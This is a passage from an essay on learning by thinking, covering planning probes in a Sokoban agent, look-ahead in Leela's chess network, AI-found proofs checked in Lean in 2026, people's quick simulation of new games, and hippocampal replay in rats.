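In 1,000 levels, Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of processing. The arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did, as we would expect if it was improving a plan.

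### Changing the plan

The arrows might still have been a by-product that played no part in the agent's choices, so Bush and colleagues changed them to find out. The probe's 32 weights for "never" show how the network represents a square that is not on the agent's planned route. The team could make the network represent a square this way by adding those weights to the network's own numbers for that square.

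They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They marked the short route "never" and added a single arrow at the start of the long one. In 200 levels the routes were for the agent, and in another 200 they were for a box. Each set came from rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they repeated everything with random weights of about the same size. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route.

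| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe's weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe's weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights did surprisingly well in some columns. For the agent's route, their results had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points across sets, so some sets must have worked in most levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance on the short route can keep the agent from taking it. The comparison is clearest for the box's route in the third layer, where random weights hardly ever worked and the probe's weights worked four times out of five.

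Finally, the team saved a copy of the network after every million steps of early training. The copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also gained more from waiting.

This goes further than the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that a capable agent's choices contain a model but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also confirms Demski's worry that a learner judged only by reward may learn to predict without being told to.

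The study does not show that an agent has to plan to play Sokoban well. The experimenters redirected the network's plans but did not remove its ability to plan, so they did not test how well it could play without planning. The network's design also suited the task, with one set of numbers for each square and repeated processing before each move. The team found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

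### Look-ahead in a chess network

A year earlier, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the internals of Leela Chess Zero's neural network. Even without Leela's search program, the network reaches a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. It processes each position in a single pass through 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares.

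In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4. A network could choose the knight move because it has seen many similar sacrifices, or because it has somehow taken the later rook move into account. The researchers reasoned that in the second case, the numbers the network computes for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

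They tested this by activation patching. They changed one detail of the position so that the knight move was no longer good, and ran the network on both versions. Then they reran it on the original, but replaced its activations for a single square with those from the altered version. If the network's confidence in the right move drops, the replaced activations contained information that the move depended on. They chose alterations that barely changed a weaker chess network's output, so that superficial features of the position would not explain the result.

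In the tenth layer, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. Replacing the numbers for the most influential other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, had an average effect equivalent to cutting it from 50% to 37%.

They also found a path the information travels along. The network has about 1.5 million connection strengths that control how much one square's numbers influence another's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, zeroing a single one, which links the third move's square to the first move's, was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. When the network clearly favoured one line of play, a probe could read the best third move from its numbers with 92% accuracy.

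Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500, discarding those that the weaker network could solve and those that Leela's network got wrong. This left the positions where look-ahead was most likely to occur and succeed, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the square the first player had just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

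Leela's network normally sees earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up, explains that Jenner's team had adapted it to see only the current position, without loss of strength. So the network couldn't have picked up the plan from the moves that led to that position.

A later paper on the same network, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior: Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), makes its look-ahead seem less decisive. Learned priors are preferences for certain moves that the network acquired in training. A human player may likewise see that a sacrifice leads to mate and still recapture out of habit. Finding look-ahead in a network does not establish how often it determines the move, let alone that the network needs it to play well.

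### Calculating and learning from calculations

Neither observation fully supports Demski's main claim that agents improve their ways of thinking by seeing how calculations come out. The Sokoban agent calculates the results of hypothetical moves, but its weights stay fixed after training, so considering and rejecting a route in one level doesn't make it better at judging routes in the next.

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from 250 million steps of experience in the game, which would take a person almost eight years of nonstop play at one move per second. Demski, by contrast, was thinking of an agent with little experience. The Sokoban agent simulates but did not learn quickly, so finding simulation inside an agent does not explain quick learning.

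*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes how a search program guided by a Leela network chose the moves in the games used to train Leela's chess network. The network therefore learned from calculated lines, as AlphaZero did, and it apparently learned to look ahead somewhat on its own. But its developers arranged this training, and the chess evidence doesn't show that a network would arrange it for itself.

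An experimenter could look for such learning directly by letting a trained agent that keeps some memory between levels spend extra time on one level, then measuring whether it solves a different level with fewer rounds of processing. Bush and colleagues measured only whether the extra time helped with the level the agent was working on.

### Machine proofs in 2026

No formal deduction is visible in either network. Mathematics is the natural place to look for it, and AI systems became very good at mathematics in 2026.

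In September, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. People had wondered for about 90 years whether the smooth flow of a fluid in three dimensions can break down (OpenAI, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). An internal OpenAI system proved that it can under the standard equations. By 21 September, the same model had also resolved more than 100 other open problems across most areas of mathematics, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

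On 6 October the company released results on 372 problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal Claude models. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the primes are spaced.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that the leading AI models have recently become superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. In the last few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with a lot of help from them, solved dozens. Only a few years earlier, as djbinder recalls, people had mocked such models because they could not reliably multiply numbers.

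These systems can get logic in three ways. A designer can build it in, as McCarthy wanted to do with the advice taker. A network can learn to deduce during training. Or a system can use a separate program, such as the checker for the formal language Lean.

| System | Where its skill at deduction comes from | What the proof checker does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Training on formal proofs | Decides which attempts succeed, in training and in use |
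| OpenAI's internal model | Training that OpenAI has not described | Checks formal versions of many of the finished proofs |
| Claude models with Alpöge | Training, with guidance from an expert | Checks the whole proof, which exists only as Lean code |

AlphaProof is a specialised system that works in Lean from the start. The other two are general models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to an internal frontier model, the industry's term for its most capable general-purpose models. The company intends to release the model to scientists. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, an ordinary paid service.

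According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the model's agents reached the solution to the fluid problem about 88 hours after they started. After they had found it, another general model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and have it checked.

The October results support the same conclusion. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that four days after the release, 42% of the 372 results had a complete proof in Lean. The model had written the others in ordinary mathematical language. So a general model can learn to deduce well enough to solve open problems without built-in rules of proof. This is evidence against the old hope of starting from axioms, but not against McCarthy's view that deduction is essential to some kinds of thinking.

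OpenAI's October announcement doesn't explain the training, so it is harder to say how the model learned this. A proof checker may well have supplied some of the rewards, in which case the model learned from computations in much the way AlphaProof did. Outsiders can't tell from the results, and OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

### What a proof checker adds

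Informal proofs contain mistakes. Leech and colleagues report that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of its October proofs and repaired another 14. Such corrections are normal for new mathematics. A mathematician can usually find such mistakes by reading, but nobody could do that for the Riemann hypothesis.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and says that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. At the time of release, nobody could explain the argument from beginning to end.

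Suppose a very careful reasoner makes a mistake in only one lemma out of 100,000. We should then expect about eight mistakes in a proof of this length, and the chance of none is about 0.03%. Without a checker, we would have little reason to trust such a proof, even from a reasoner this careful.

Lean's checker, or kernel, is a small program that compares every step of a proof with a fixed set of rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof a day after its release. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement, and several independently written kernels accepted the proof. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized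 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a second kernel checked 1,484,729 declarations and found no errors.

Built-in logic checks the steps here, while trained models and people find them. People also contributed much more in one case than in the other. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*'s report that Alpöge guided Claude through repeated work on one problem, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

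### Whether deduction helps outside mathematics

Deduction lets these systems establish results that no amount of practice on examples could. One of the October results concerns the zeta function's important zeros, all of which lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. The model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8. Such a zero could have been in infinitely many places, so nobody could have established this by calculating cases. A single case is enough for a counterexample, but only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples.

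But this doesn't yet answer Kosoy's question of how logic helps an agent earn more reward. In mathematics, the proof is the goal, so a system that can prove things does better. That leaves open whether deduction also helps an agent with a different goal.

Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the same result as "none". It removes randomness from some algorithms, such as one that tests whether a number is prime. The existing version uses random checks, each of which detects a number that isn't prime at least three times out of four. After 20 checks, such a number has less than one chance in a trillion of passing as prime. Anyone who only needs to know which numbers are prime, for example to encrypt a message, gains almost nothing from the proof.

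The machine proofs don't show that a mathematician has to reason by deduction either. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including proofs, so they may use deduction because people do. No one has trained an equally capable system without such material. The models also aren't short of experience, since they started with the results of other people's calculations.

### A minute with the rules of a new game

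Psychologists have put real people in almost the same position as the woman on the train. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) gave participants the rules of simple, unfamiliar board games that resembled tic-tac-toe, in which players try to get a number of pieces in a row. After thinking for about a minute, and before playing anyone, participants had to judge how fair and how much fun each game would be.

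Zhang and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a model that simulates a few partial games, in which the players pursue obvious goals but hardly look ahead. This very limited model captured people's judgements.

The counter game shows why it matters that the imagined players have goals. In random games with five counters left, taking one wins only somewhat more often than the other moves, so a player would have to imagine many games to notice the difference. But if the imagined players take the last counter whenever they can, taking one always wins and the other moves always lose, so imagining one game for each move is enough.

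This advantage fades when the end of the game is far away. With 21 counters and the same imagined players, taking one, the right first move, wins 49.8% of games, while taking two wins 50.2% and taking three wins 50.5%. A short simulation like this works well for detecting an immediate danger, but it would not have revealed that multiples of four are losing positions.

A few imagined games can give a fair impression of a new game. Suppose the first player wins 60% of the time. Someone who imagines five games has a 68% chance of seeing the first player win most of them. With 50 games, that chance rises to about 90%. This is a modest improvement for ten times as much thought, and it may not be worth the effort for someone who is only deciding whether to play.

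*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) extends this work to more kinds of judgement and to actual play. "Flat" means the simulation doesn't search deeply. The paper's model, the Intuitive Gamer, predicts how novices estimate the likely result of an unfamiliar game, how much they expect to enjoy it, and which moves they make. It predicted their moves better than models that calculate more and models that calculate less. However, a model of an expert player sometimes matched people's confidence more closely, and the Intuitive Gamer's predictions of people's moves were sometimes overconfident.

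This is the closest observation to Demski's description, since people with no experience of a game form sensible views of it by thinking. The model also needs neither proofs nor deep search. But the model can fit people's answers even if people reach those answers in a different way. All the participants had years of experience with other games and with other people. Someone who has played many games may remember that moving first is usually an advantage on a small board, and give the same answer without imagining anything.

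The studies also don't measure whether thinking for a minute makes anyone play better. To test this, half of a group could think about the rules for a minute while the other half did something unrelated, and then the two halves could play each other. If the thinkers won more of their first games, thinking would have improved their play. The other half might still catch up after a few games, so this result would show that thinking reduces the experience players need, but not that they must think to play well.

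### How thinking can teach anything

In the 2024 review *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo collects evidence that people learn in this way well beyond games. She describes four main kinds of such learning: explaining things to oneself, simulating events in the mind, comparing one thing with another, and reasoning. Cognitive scientists have studied these less than learning from observation. A chess player might explain to herself why she lost, imagine the game with a different tenth move, notice that a new ending resembles one she knows, or work out that a bishop can never attack a certain square.

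Lombrozo asks how a mind can get new knowledge out of what it already contains, a problem that the assumption of logical omniscience hides. Her answer, like others in this field, depends on limited resources. She argues that a mind can't store its knowledge in a form suited to every goal it may one day have, because its goals vary and its surroundings are uncertain, so it has to construct the form it needs "on demand". The woman on the train knew how a knight moves, but she had no reason to count the squares her knights could reach until she wondered where to put them.

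She extends the idea to AI systems, which can also correct themselves and reach new conclusions without further input. The argument gives a reason why any limited mind with changing goals would benefit from learning by thinking. It doesn't apply to a mind with one fixed goal, which could store its knowledge in the right form from the start.

### Replay in rats

People can report what they are thinking, though not always accurately. In rats, neuroscientists can record brain activity that looks like thinking. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, fire when a rat is in a particular place. When the rat later rests, the cells for places along a route often fire again in order, within a fraction of a second. Neuroscientists call this replay.

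Recordings alone can't show whether replay affects learning, so in 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted it in rats learning to find food on a W-shaped track. A rat had to return to the middle arm after visiting either outer arm, then go to the outer arm it had not visited last. That second choice requires memory. Whenever the researchers detected one of the bursts of brain activity in which replay occurs, they cut it short with a small electrical pulse. Other rats got the same pulses slightly too late to interrupt the bursts. The rats with interrupted bursts were worse at learning to choose the correct outer arm.

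This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the process and learning got worse. But the pulse stopped everything that happened in those bursts, so something other than replay might have mattered. Replaying routes a rat has already run is also more like reviewing old experience than imagining a new case. And the rats with interrupted bursts learned to return to the middle arm just as well as the others, so they could learn at least that half of the task without the bursts.
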